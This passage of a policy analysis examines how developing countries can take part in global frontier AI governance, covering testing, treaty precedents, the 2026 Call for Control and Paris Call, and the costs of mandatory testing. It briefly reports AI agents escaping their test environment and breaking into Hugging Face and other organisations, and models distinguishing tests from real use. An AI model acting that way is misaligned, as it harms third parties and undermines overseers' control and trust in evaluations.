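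The answer depends on who decides what to test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates the authority to supply tasks, data or languages from the authority to set the framework, including what counts as harm and how to score it. In a later joint test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers designed tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which are close to Mottley's bank robbery. The testers gave agents Swahili instructions from malicious users and from innocent users whose requests were ambiguous or risky (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model itself.

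The categories of harm that testers use affect their results. AfriGuard built its categories from company policies and an existing benchmark, then consulted two specialists in African AI governance. Models did worst on systematic and ethical risks, which African policy papers had already raised as concerns. A testing team that takes its categories only from American companies could miss some of these harms, even with excellent translators.

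### Compliance: would outsiders follow the rules?

Adan first argues that if most countries restrict a dangerous activity and one doesn't, the activity can move there. Her example is software for designing biological molecules, which may need little computing power. A single country that let developers publish a tool useful for making weapons could undermine the restrictions in all the others.

For frontier models, the danger of regulatory havens is mostly in the future. No frontier developer is known to have moved to a developing country to escape regulation. Training such a model takes enormous amounts of power and advanced chips, and the United States can restrict chip exports, which is a more direct way to stop a haven from forming than a treaty. The argument for including developing countries gets stronger as models that run on modest equipment gain abilities that only frontier models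 used to have. By then, enforcing the rules will require police, courts and regulators in many countries, and governments will have to decide whether to use them for a purpose that other countries chose.

Adan's second argument is that countries are more willing to follow rules that they helped make. She points to two failures that she thinks exclusion helped to cause: the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which OECD governments negotiated in the 1990s, and the later Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which covered fake goods and copyright. Neither is a strong example, because opponents in rich countries did most to defeat both treaties, although exclusion added to the suspicion. The investment talks broke down in 1998 after France withdrew, amid public protests and disputes among the rich members. The European Parliament rejected the anti-counterfeiting treaty in 2012, mainly over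 fears about internet freedom and privacy. That treaty also didn't exclude all developing countries, since Mexico and Morocco helped negotiate it.

Adan also gives two counterexamples. Many governments copied the EU's data protection law without having voted on it, and more than 130 countries joined a minimum tax on large companies that began in the OECD and the G20. Yet copying a law is easier than enforcing it. Okolo and Raji cite critics who find that European data rules fit poorly with the norms, economies and enforcement capacity of many importing countries. Participants at a February 2026 meeting also worried that a patchwork of national rules could lock developing countries into other people's systems, according to *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026).

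The tax deal is also less successful than it looks. When the OECD announced it in October 2021, 136 of the 140 countries in the talks agreed, but Kenya and Nigeria were among the four that did not. The following year, Nigeria, acting for the African states, put forward the UN resolution that led to talks on a separate UN tax convention. Both countries had formally taken part in the OECD process, but many African officials thought richer countries had settled the main terms. This is good evidence for Adan's warning about rival forums, and shows that an invitation is not enough to prevent them.

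The same warning applies to AI. In 2023 Adan expected China to fill the gap if Western governments left the Global South out, and 29 countries have since signed the agreement to set up Beijing's World AI Cooperation Organization. That fits her prediction, although some may have joined for investment or training and would have done so even if Western governments had included them.

General research on compliance gives mixed support. Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems found that the arrangements that lasted usually let most users take part in changing the rules. But these findings may not apply to governments. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states mostly keep their treaties because they sign ones that require little of them. On that view, a broad AI agreement could have excellent compliance because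 it was weak. The New Delhi declaration, for example, would be easy for all 90 signatory countries to honour.

### Fairness: should the people affected have a say?

According to the first three arguments, including developing countries would lead to better rules. The fairness argument is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, even if the outcome would be the same without them. Mottley holds a version of this view. Xinhua reports that she wants all countries to be able to develop, test and adopt AI in the way they choose.

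The argument is strongest where the decision involves values as well as facts. Anthony and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether a patient has tuberculosis. Its developers can reduce false alarms or missed cases, but usually not both, and the right balance depends on how bad each mistake is for the patient. An engineer in San Francisco has no special authority to choose that balance for patients in Malawi. Frontier rules involve similar judgements, such as how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable in return for better medicine. A country with few doctors might accept more risk than a rich one for the sake of the medicine, or less because it would gain little of the profit.

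Choosing which harms to regulate is also a matter of judgement. According to Okolo and Raji, the African Union's AI strategy groups risks under four headings: environmental damage, system-level problems such as bias, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values. Only some of these overlap with the risks of weapons and loss of control that dominate the frontier talks. An African Union negotiator at Bletchley would presumably have proposed a longer list of risks.

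The fairness argument for including developing countries is easily confused with the practical ones. Anthony and colleagues cite a 2021 poll by the Lloyd's Register Foundation in which distrust of AI was highest in lower-income countries. Consulting these countries might raise trust and therefore adoption, but that is a practical reason to include them, and it would no longer apply if an advertising campaign worked better.

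The principle alone doesn't determine how much influence each country should have, because frontier AI affects almost everyone. One vote per state gives Barbados the same weight as India, which has about 5,000 times as many people. A government also may not speak for the people affected. A minister may want cheap data centres while the residents near one want to keep their water, as in the 2023 dispute in Santiago. Including states therefore only partly satisfies the principle.

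The hardest case is one where a small group would make the world safer. Kenyans have as much to lose from an engineered pandemic as anyone else, and a Kenyan might reasonably prefer strong rules written by two governments to weak ones written by 193. Adan herself accepts that practical considerations count. Anyone who gives fairness some but not absolute weight therefore has to ask whether small groups produce stronger rules.

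### The case for a small group

A few actors control the technology. In New Delhi, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, described the global north of AI as "two countries and a few companies". The UN panel estimates that the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. If both governments and a handful of companies agreed to stop a dangerous kind of training, it would largely stop, but it would carry on if only the other 191 UN members agreed.

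Speed is the second reason. If the length of software task that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, as the panel estimated, it would grow between 11 and 64 times during a two-year negotiation:

2^(24/7) ≈ 11 and 2^(24/4) = 64

A text that takes two years to negotiate could cover systems that no longer matter. Guterres acknowledged this problem in Bridgetown when he said that AI's evolution "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". He was asking for slower AI development, but a small group would say that faster diplomacy is more realistic.

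The third reason is that large forums tend to weaken texts. Frontier risk disappeared from the summit statements as the list of signatories grew, though the order of events suggests that the hosts' priorities and great-power politics mattered more than the number of developing countries. The Berliner Zeitung cites the UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons as a warning, since just before the Bridgetown summit governments extended them until 2028 without having reached a treaty. But those talks require consensus, which gives the states with the most weapons a veto, and military powers such as Russia have been among the main opponents of binding rules. Most developing countries that have taken a position want a treaty.

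Secrecy is a fourth reason, and it may be the strongest. The most useful test results show exactly how a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid. Sharing them with 193 governments would raise the chance of a leak, so a large conference can't discuss them in detail the way a small group with secure laboratories can.

### Test one: Washington and Beijing

In 2026 the United States and China, the two governments that matter most for frontier AI rules, held talks on AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and the Chinese account said that AI should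 stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the American and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

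The dialogue supports the argument that small groups act faster. Two governments set up a line for AI emergencies in a few weeks, while the UN was still asking its members to begin discussing a framework. The dialogue gives little support to the argument that small groups make stronger rules, since even a forum of two can be vague when the two are rivals. The two sides have not published any shared test, threshold for dangerous abilities or duty on companies, and each described the November talks in its own words.

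The dialogue also does not help the Barbadian bank. If an American agent caused an incident in China, officials could use a direct line. Barbados has no such line to either government and would depend on ordinary diplomacy or whatever information Washington chose to share.

### Test two: nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the closest parallel to frontier AI as a technology that a few states control and the rest fear. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty to a committee of 18 countries in Geneva. Eight members, including Brazil, Nigeria, India, Mexico, Ethiopia and Egypt, belonged to neither superpower's alliance. They obtained changes or additions in two articles. Article IV protects each country's right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all parties to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith.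 The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, and about 190 states now belong to it.

This history is a fairly good model of how a few states draft a treaty and many join it, and it shows that middle-sized countries can improve a text when the great powers need their signatures. It is poor evidence that countries follow rules they helped make. Nigeria, Brazil and India all sat on the committee. Nigeria signed the treaty on the first day and ratified it within months, but Brazil stayed out for 30 years, and India has never joined and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Brazil and India thought the treaty unfair because it let five countries keep their weapons while everyone else gave up the option, and sitting on the committee did not remove that objection.

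Many developing countries regard Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which covers disarmament, as a broken promise because the five recognised nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, which none of the nuclear powers has joined. If frontier AI rules promised poor countries chips and training in return for accepting controls, failing to deliver them could cause the same resentment.

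Another body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, took on verification. Twelve countries, including Brazil and India, prepared its statute, and a conference of 81 approved it in October 1956. Its inspectors now check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. They missed a secret programme in Iraq that was discovered only in 1991, after the Gulf War, and governments then agreed to a stronger inspection protocol. AI would be harder to inspect in one respect, because inspectors can weigh enriched uranium to find out whether any is missing, but a thief can copy a model file and leave the original intact.

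### Test three: aircraft

Aviation rules began with much broader participation. In late 1944, 52 countries met in Chicago and agreed on the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The Soviet Union did not attend and joined only in 1970. The United States dominated aircraft production then, much as it dominates frontier AI now, but it still wanted a wide agreement because its airlines needed permission to land abroad.

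The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has a universal membership and a smaller group that makes decisions. All 193 member states meet in an assembly and elect a council of 36, with seats for the main air transport countries, for those that provide the most navigation facilities and for regions that would otherwise be unrepresented. The council can adopt technical standards by a two-thirds vote. A country that can't meet a standard has to notify the others. Since 1999 ICAO has also audited how well governments oversee safety.

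Market access gives even governments with few resources a concrete reason to improve their regulators and meet ICAO standards. The United States assesses whether other countries' regulators meet those standards and limits flights by their airlines if they don't. Kenya passed the assessment in 2017, and Kenya Airways began direct flights to New York the next year.

Frontier AI differs from aviation in ways that favour the small group. Aircraft crashes are visible, investigators can usually find the cause, and no airline gains from hiding how to avoid one. An AI company may hide a failed safety test from competitors, and its models can reach users without any equivalent of the permission an aircraft needs to land. Aviation also had years to develop its rules while aircraft changed fairly slowly. Still, aviation shows that a body with broad membership can make technical decisions quickly if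 members delegate some of them.

### A few negotiate, many ratify and verify

The histories suggest a compromise between the summits' open guest lists and a private deal between two powers. The United States, China and the other countries with frontier developers would first negotiate the parts that only they can carry out, such as when a company must pause training and who may examine a model. They would then give the draft to all governments while it could still be changed. Countries that ratified would accept duties such as reporting incidents and stopping dangerous developers from setting up on their territory. In return, they would get warnings, help with testing and a procedure for compensation.

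Other countries could do part of the verification without seeing the most sensitive results. If developers gave them access, Kenya's institute could test whether safeguards work in Swahili, and a Nigerian team could do the same in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. A few secure institutes could keep the details of a model's ability to design a pathogen and publish only whether the model had passed.

Developing countries are in the weakest position at the second stage. If the drafters have already settled everything that matters, the others can only accept or refuse, as Kenya and Nigeria refused the tax deal. Elected regional seats in the drafting group, modelled on ICAO's council, would reduce that risk. They would slow the talks somewhat, but a dozen negotiators are still far fewer than 193.

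Developing countries would have some leverage even without seats at the talks. Macron's idea of tying market access to the Paris Call is one way to use it. At the New Delhi event, Urvashi Aneja, who runs the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, argued that governments in the Global South could use public procurement similarly, by writing safety conditions into contracts for the systems they buy. Barbados would have little weight alone, but a Caribbean or African group whose members all asked for the same tests would be a larger customer, so a company would have more to lose by refusing.

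The first stage is the weak point for everyone because it depends on the United States and China, whose dialogue has produced nothing that other countries could ratify. A conference of developing countries can't replace an agreement between them, but it could draft the clauses on incidents, languages and compensation now, so that a text is ready if a serious accident makes the two powers want one quickly.

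## Do developing countries want frontier AI to be controlled?

Developing countries have no common position on controlling frontier AI. In one week of September 2026, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed a call for international oversight of the most capable models, Nigeria's vice president told the UN General Assembly that his country would not surrender its technological future "to paranoia", and Argentina's president promised not to regulate in advance. Pakistan's foreign minister wanted human control of AI but worried about who would exercise it.

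*Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, who presided over the UN General Assembly's debate, counted 128 delegations that raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Most of the passages that journalists quoted concern AI in general, and a minister can praise AI in hospitals without taking a view on limits for the few models at the frontier.

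### The Call for Control

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Anthropic and Meta then revealed that their models had also broken into other organisations during tests. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that on 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance of this above 10%. It also reports that days later the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development.

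Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. The signatories cite AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives their three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
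- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The signatories direct the demand for mandatory testing at companies, but only governments can make tests mandatory for all companies, and the leaders did not promise to pass such laws. They also set no thresholds, although ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for them by early 2025. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding and creates neither a UN agency nor a global testing regime.

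The leaders also want to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". This is a limited concession to poorer countries, because a government could receive a cheaper medicine that a frontier model helped to design and still be unable to use the model. The promise of trusted evaluation in all regions is more specific, but nobody has offered money for it. Nick Moes, who runs The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, welcomed the Call but told Radio Generation that governments would need to commit diplomatic, political and financial resources.

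Twenty-two leaders signed at launch, two of them from Finland.

| Region | Signatories on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Africa | William Ruto (Kenya), Cyril Ramaphosa (South Africa) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | none |
| Middle East | Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani (Bahrain), Hakan Fidan (Türkiye), Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates) |
| Rest of Asia | Kassym-Jomart Tokayev (Kazakhstan), Lawrence Wong (Singapore) |
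| Nordic and Baltic countries | Jonas Gahr Støre (Norway), Alexander Stubb and Petteri Orpo (Finland), Mette Frederiksen (Denmark), Kristrún Frostadóttir (Iceland), Kristen Michal (Estonia), Edgars Rinkēvičs (Latvia) |
| Rest of Europe | Ursula von der Leyen (European Commission), Friedrich Merz (Germany), Micheál Martin (Ireland), Maia Sandu (Moldova), Rob Jetten (Netherlands), Pedro Sánchez (Spain) |
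| North America and Oceania | Mark Carney (Canada), Anthony Albanese (Australia) |

The signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission. Five of the 20 countries are low- or middle-income (Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye), a smaller share than at Bletchley. The United States, China, Britain and France, where most frontier developers are based, did not sign. The Asian countries involved include Singapore, Kazakhstan and the Gulf states, although The Straits Times calls Singapore the only one.

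Støre and Stubb held an online meeting on 28 October with leaders from 31 countries, including Romania, which was not on the launch list. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports that experts from interested states will next study possible international mechanisms and ways to make AI safer. By the eve of the Bridgetown summit in November, 32 states had signed, 12 more than at launch, but reports of the total don't name them. Neither Nigeria nor Brazil signed in September, and there is no known report that either has joined since, though either may have.

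### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Macron gathered governments and companies in Paris to sign a more detailed text, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Its signatories want AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", and they mention the Call for Control among the efforts they are building on.

The developers promised to publish the known capabilities, limits and risks of their models, admit qualified independent evaluators and set up ways to shut a system down. Governments plan to create confidential channels for whistleblowers. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that policymakers also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders. This may be the most valuable promise in the text for countries that import AI, because a bank in Barbados or Kenya currently has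 no clear claim against a foreign developer.

Six governments signed on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. None represents a developing country. Sierra Leone's leader took part in the meeting, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* does not list the country among the signatories. Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not. Two weeks later, in a video message to Bridgetown, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to RTTNews' *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026).

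*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text is too weak to enforce. That objection is especially strong for poorer states. A French regulator who finds that Mistral has broken its promise can at least take the matter up with a company in their own country, but a regulator in Sierra Leone cannot.

### The speeches in New York

On 23 September, in the same week as the General Assembly debate, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on frontier AI risk. Yoshua Bengio also briefed the Council and told it that "the dangers are real and imminent" (The Korea Times, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common standards for testing, verification and incident reports. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed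 a global regulatory body, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

The table summarises what leaders and ministers said or signed that week. Most of the statements come from *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). It covers a selection of about a dozen governments, so the table shows the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

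| Country | Main position | Signed the Call at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Human control of AI, with capabilities shared between countries | Yes |
| South Africa | An African stake in the rules, and more value from its minerals | Yes |
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI | Yes |
| Pakistan | Human control, without new barriers to access | No |
| Brazil | Regulation of AI and large technology companies | No |
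| DR Congo | A part in writing standards, and a fund for capacity | No |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access | No |
| India | Each nation's right to develop its own models | No |
| Nigeria | AI for development, without "paranoia" | No |
| Argentina | No regulation in advance | No |
| Barbados (high-income) | Rules that every state has had a chance to shape | No |

A missing signature on the Call does not prove opposition to controls on frontier AI. Erdoğan's proposed convention would go further than the Call, and so might the regulation that President Lula of Brazil wants. The differences come from separate disagreements over how great the danger is, what access would be lost and who would be in charge.

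### How serious is the danger?

Delivering President Bola Tinubu's address on 24 September, Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. He said that much of the anxiety about AI reflects distrust that people have allowed to grow among themselves (Naija News, *Full Speech*, 2026).

The knife is a fair comparison for misuse, such as a criminal asking a model for help with a cyberattack, but it leaves out loss of control. A knife does nothing on its own, whereas the agents in the July incident attacked Hugging Face without their developer intending it. A government that thinks of AI only as a tool will think it is enough to punish bad users, and will have little reason to test the models.

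But Shettima did not reject any particular control on frontier models. Later in the same speech he listed cyberattacks among the dangers that exploit gaps between national responses, and asked governments to exchange intelligence and strengthen their institutions. The Call's signatories give much the same reason for sharing incident reports. Nigeria also signed the 2024 Seoul text on severe risks from frontier models. Jahangir and Hendrix are right that Shettima objected to putting risk first, but that does not make Nigeria an opponent of testing.

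Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argued that government control over AI innovation would give some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. He promised tax incentives, limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents, and no pre-emptive regulation. His position is close to that of President Trump, who told the Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

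Argentina's limited liability could also affect people in other countries. If a firm in Buenos Aires ran an agent that emptied accounts in Nairobi, Argentine law might cap what the victims could recover, even as the Paris signatories try to make such claims easier. Adan warned in 2023 that one permissive country can weaken everyone else's rules. That would then be true of damages, long before any developing country could host a frontier developer.

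Lula thinks the danger is much greater. On 22 September he told the Assembly that failing to regulate AI and the large technology companies would be an unforgivable historic omission. He accused a handful of "techno-oligarchs" of running a race without ethical brakes and disregarding the UN and its Scientific Panel, according to the text in Veja's *Leia a íntegra do discurso do presidente Lula*. Jornal de Brasília has also reported that he called AI a monster that will get out of control. But the harms he described most concretely in New York were to children and elections. Infobae's *Lula acusa a los "tecnoligarcas" de promover una "carrera sin frenos éticos"* (2026) reports that he accused companies of leaving families the impossible task of facing the algorithms, and warned about false news in the election campaign he was then fighting.

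### Who would lose access?

"Pacing" means deliberately controlling how fast the most advanced AI develops. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. They wanted governments to be able to "buy time" if AI began improving itself faster than people could understand or control it, but they did not ask for a pause. They argued that no company would slow down while its rivals continued.

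Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, responded to this idea at the Security Council. He took the calls for pacing seriously but said that it "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", in which a few countries or companies decide who may use the technology. At the Council in November, Pakistan's ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, extended the warning to infrastructure. According to the Turkish report *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*, he said that measures governments take in the name of technological security should not block other countries' access, and that every state keeps the right to use technology for peaceful purposes.

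That right resembles the one in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan has itself been subject to export controls because it has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. It does support some limits on AI. In the same speech, Shah said that AI must never target nuclear command systems and that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under human control (News, *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control*, 2026).

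Whether Dar's fear is justified depends on the kind of control. If every developer had to wait six months before training a larger model, Pakistanis would wait no longer than Americans. In one sense they would gain, because the open models that anyone can download would get closer to the frontier. Control would become gatekeeping if companies kept training and using stronger models internally, or sold them only to approved customers in friendly countries, while everyone else had to wait for safety reasons. Restrictions on open models or chip exports would have a similar effect.

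Because India hopes to produce its own models, it would lose more than Pakistan from a general slowdown. Its external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem through "its own models and deployment strategies". A fixed limit on computing power for training would leave American and Chinese companies with the models they already have and stop an Indian company from catching up. India could still accept a rule that every developer must test models above a certain capability, because that rule would not keep Indian companies behind.

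Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, wants to close a gap that already exists through technology transfer, skills and affordable access. Removing every proposed safety control would not provide Bangladesh with electricity or training.

### Are the controllers trusted?

Lula objects to who holds the power as much as to the technology. In New Delhi in February, he said that when a few people control the algorithms and digital infrastructure, the result is domination, not innovation. He compared AI to atomic energy and genetic engineering, and said the rules would determine who takes part and who is exploited. ABC Color's *Lula advierte que el control de la IA por unos pocos* (2026) reports that he regarded the UN as the only forum universal enough to lead.

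African ministers also argued for a role in writing the rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had too little part in creating. The DRC's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt. South Africa's Ronald Lamola made the same connection when he said that Africa "must have a stake" in the rules. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued for a say only on the grounds that AI will affect every state.

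South Africa shows that a government can want both control and influence. Ramaphosa signed the Call nine days after proposing an independent evaluation mechanism to BRICS, and three days later Lamola asked for a say in the rules. The Call is compatible with both aims because its third demand is addressed to the UN's members, who could all help to design the institution. They might not do so on equal terms, since the countries with the models also have most of the experts.

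Some governments look to China as well as the UN. Pakistan's foreign minister backed the China-led body for AI cooperation, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), and Lula has highlighted Brazil's part in that project. The body gives them an alternative to institutions dominated by Western governments, but it does not solve the problem of self-interest, because China also has frontier companies to protect.

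Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim in July, told the Council that powerful AI itself is less of a risk than its unequal distribution between attackers and defenders, large companies and everyone else, and strong states and the rest (reported in Arabic by Asharq Al-Awsat). Hugging Face makes money by distributing open models, so the argument suits its business. But he identifies a real problem with controls, because hospitals in a country without access to the best defensive tools would have to face attackers who had obtained or stolen those tools.

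### Do development and frontier safety conflict?

The aims of spreading AI and controlling frontier AI mostly don't conflict, because they concern different systems. The tools that governments promote for schools, clinics and farms are mostly small models, open models that local developers adapt, or services that companies already sell. The Call concerns the strongest new models. Kenya's health ministry, for example, can adapt an open model to Swahili while the president asks OpenAI to admit outside testers. President Ruto pursued both aims in the week of the Middle Powers meeting.

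Safety can also support adoption. A government that puts its tax records or hospital appointments on an imported system depends on it and may have no staff who could run the service by hand if the model failed. The Paris signatories treat safety as a foundation for adoption, and developing countries have at least as much reason to do so.

Controlling frontier AI and widening access to AI do compete in some places. Ministers have little time for meetings, and donors who pay for evaluation institutes may pay for fewer computers in schools. Controls on open models would create a sharper conflict, because adapting such models is the cheapest way to build local AI. A stolen or downloaded model cannot be recalled, which is a serious reason to restrict the most dangerous ones. How much Kenya or Nigeria lost from such a restriction would depend on its threshold. A rule that covered only models able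 to give real help with a biological weapon would leave nearly all useful local projects alone, but one that covered every open model above last year's standard would affect many more of them.

Brad Smith of Microsoft told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, and that it needed to spread faster in the Global South. Microsoft would gain from a faster spread, but the two statements are consistent if that spread is limited to systems that people already understand.

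### What would mandatory testing cost an importer?

Testing before release is the measure on which the Call and the Paris text agree most clearly. For a country like Kenya, which imports frontier models, its most obvious cost is delay. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over the next decade under the right conditions. If that gain arrived evenly, a three-month delay to all new AI would leave output lower by about a tenth of a percentage point:

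4% × 3 months ÷ 120 months = 0.1%

In Kenya, whose GDP is roughly $130 billion, that is $130 million a year. If the African Development Bank's far more optimistic estimate of a 24% gain is right, the loss would be 0.6% of GDP, or about $780 million. Both figures are probably too high. Companies already test their models before release, so a legal duty to do so would cause only part of the three-month delay, and most Kenyan schools and firms are not waiting for the latest model.

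Developers would also pass the cost of testing on to users. Suppose, for illustration, that independent testing cost $10 million per model. A company with 700 million users could recover that with less than two cents from each. A small Nigerian developer with 100,000 users would need $100 from each, which would end the project. Any testing law therefore needs an exemption for models well below the frontier, including local adaptations of already tested models. Developers who adapt a tested model should still check that its safeguards work, which is much cheaper.

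The benefits are harder to measure. Testers might find that a model helps a novice make a pathogen, and the company could then fix the model before anyone in Kenya was at risk. Kenyan officials would also get evidence they could not produce themselves, provided the results reached them in usable form. At a cost of 0.1% of GDP a year, testing would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a disaster costing 10% of GDP by one percentage point. For a disaster that destroyed the whole economy, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would be enough.

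Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% risk by the end of the decade implies a risk of more than two percentage points a year, so testing that removed a twentieth of that yearly risk would be worth the delay. Someone who shares Milei's view would put the risk near zero and see only the drawbacks of delay. The arithmetic does not settle the argument, but it shows that a small risk is enough to justify a short delay.

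A duty to test before release would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened while OpenAI was testing the agents before release. Preventing it would have taken stronger containment during the test, which the signatories could include under "transparent safety protocols". Test results can also mislead, because models sometimes distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues found, and a good result in English does not guarantee one in Swahili.

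Countries that import AI would get much of the benefit whether or not they had signed anything. If California or the European Union made OpenAI test a model properly, Nigerians and Argentines would use the same safer model as Kenyans. Countries therefore lose little by not signing, which may help to explain why so few developing countries joined at launch. Kenya will gain something extra from signing only if the signatories use the tests to decide matters that a foreign legislature would neglect, such as which languages to cover and which countries to warn first.

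Test results could still lead to gatekeeping. If evaluators found that a new model was exceptionally good at discovering software vulnerabilities, its developer might reasonably limit access to vetted defenders. If only American and European firms were eligible, banks in Lagos and Karachi would remain exposed while attackers elsewhere gained similar capabilities. A testing agreement could require AI companies to apply the same security criteria to hospitals, banks and power companies in every country, which would answer much of Dar's objection without releasing the model to everyone.

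## What limits a developing country's influence once it takes part?

A duty to test frontier models would do more for the countries that import them if those countries' own officials could check the results. In September 2026, Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, said in a discussion at the UN General Assembly that few governments can judge the most advanced models, and that this will take years to change. "That means inclusion without capacity is ceremonial," he said, according to KT Press, a Rwandan news site. He described leading companies discussing standards in one room and rival governments negotiating in another, while the countries that will live with the outcome stay outside.

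Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said African countries don't each need a frontier model, but they do need enough capacity to make meaningful choices about the technology they use. Nobody has defined how much capacity is enough. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy, told Goldberg that he wanted a shared risk framework to give governments some indication.

### What it takes to judge a model

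To judge whether a new American model is safe enough for clinics, Rwanda's health ministry would need access to the model, computing power, people who can test it and a regulator that can act on the results.

With an ordinary subscription, staff could put a few thousand medical questions to the model in Kinyarwanda and count the dangerous answers. But they would learn little about whether it could help someone design a pathogen, because the company's safeguards would block most questions on that subject. To test that, evaluators need a version with the safeguards switched off, preferably before release.

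Checking a model for deception requires deeper access. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes tools that read a model's internal activity to predict whether it is being honest. Outsiders can use these tools on a closed model only if the company gives them access to that activity. The panel found that government experts mostly receive whatever test data the developers choose to share.

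The gap cited most often is in compute, usually with the figure that Africa has 0.6% of the world's data centre capacity. *Africa’s data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (Mzekandaba, 2026) takes this figure from a 2026 economic report by the Africa Data Centres Association, a trade body, and compares it with Africa's share of the world's population, rounded up to 20%. Capital FM reports that the United States has nearly 45% of capacity, which is more than 300 times as much per person as Africa has.

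The gap will not close soon either. Radio Algérie's *Africa on Track to Triple Its Data Center Capacity by 2030* (2026) cites figures from the same trade body: 360 megawatts of data centre capacity in operation, 238 under construction and 656 planned. Even if companies build all of it, Africa's share of world capacity will stay at about 0.6%, because other regions are also building fast. Electricity is now a bigger obstacle to new sites than fibre-optic connections.

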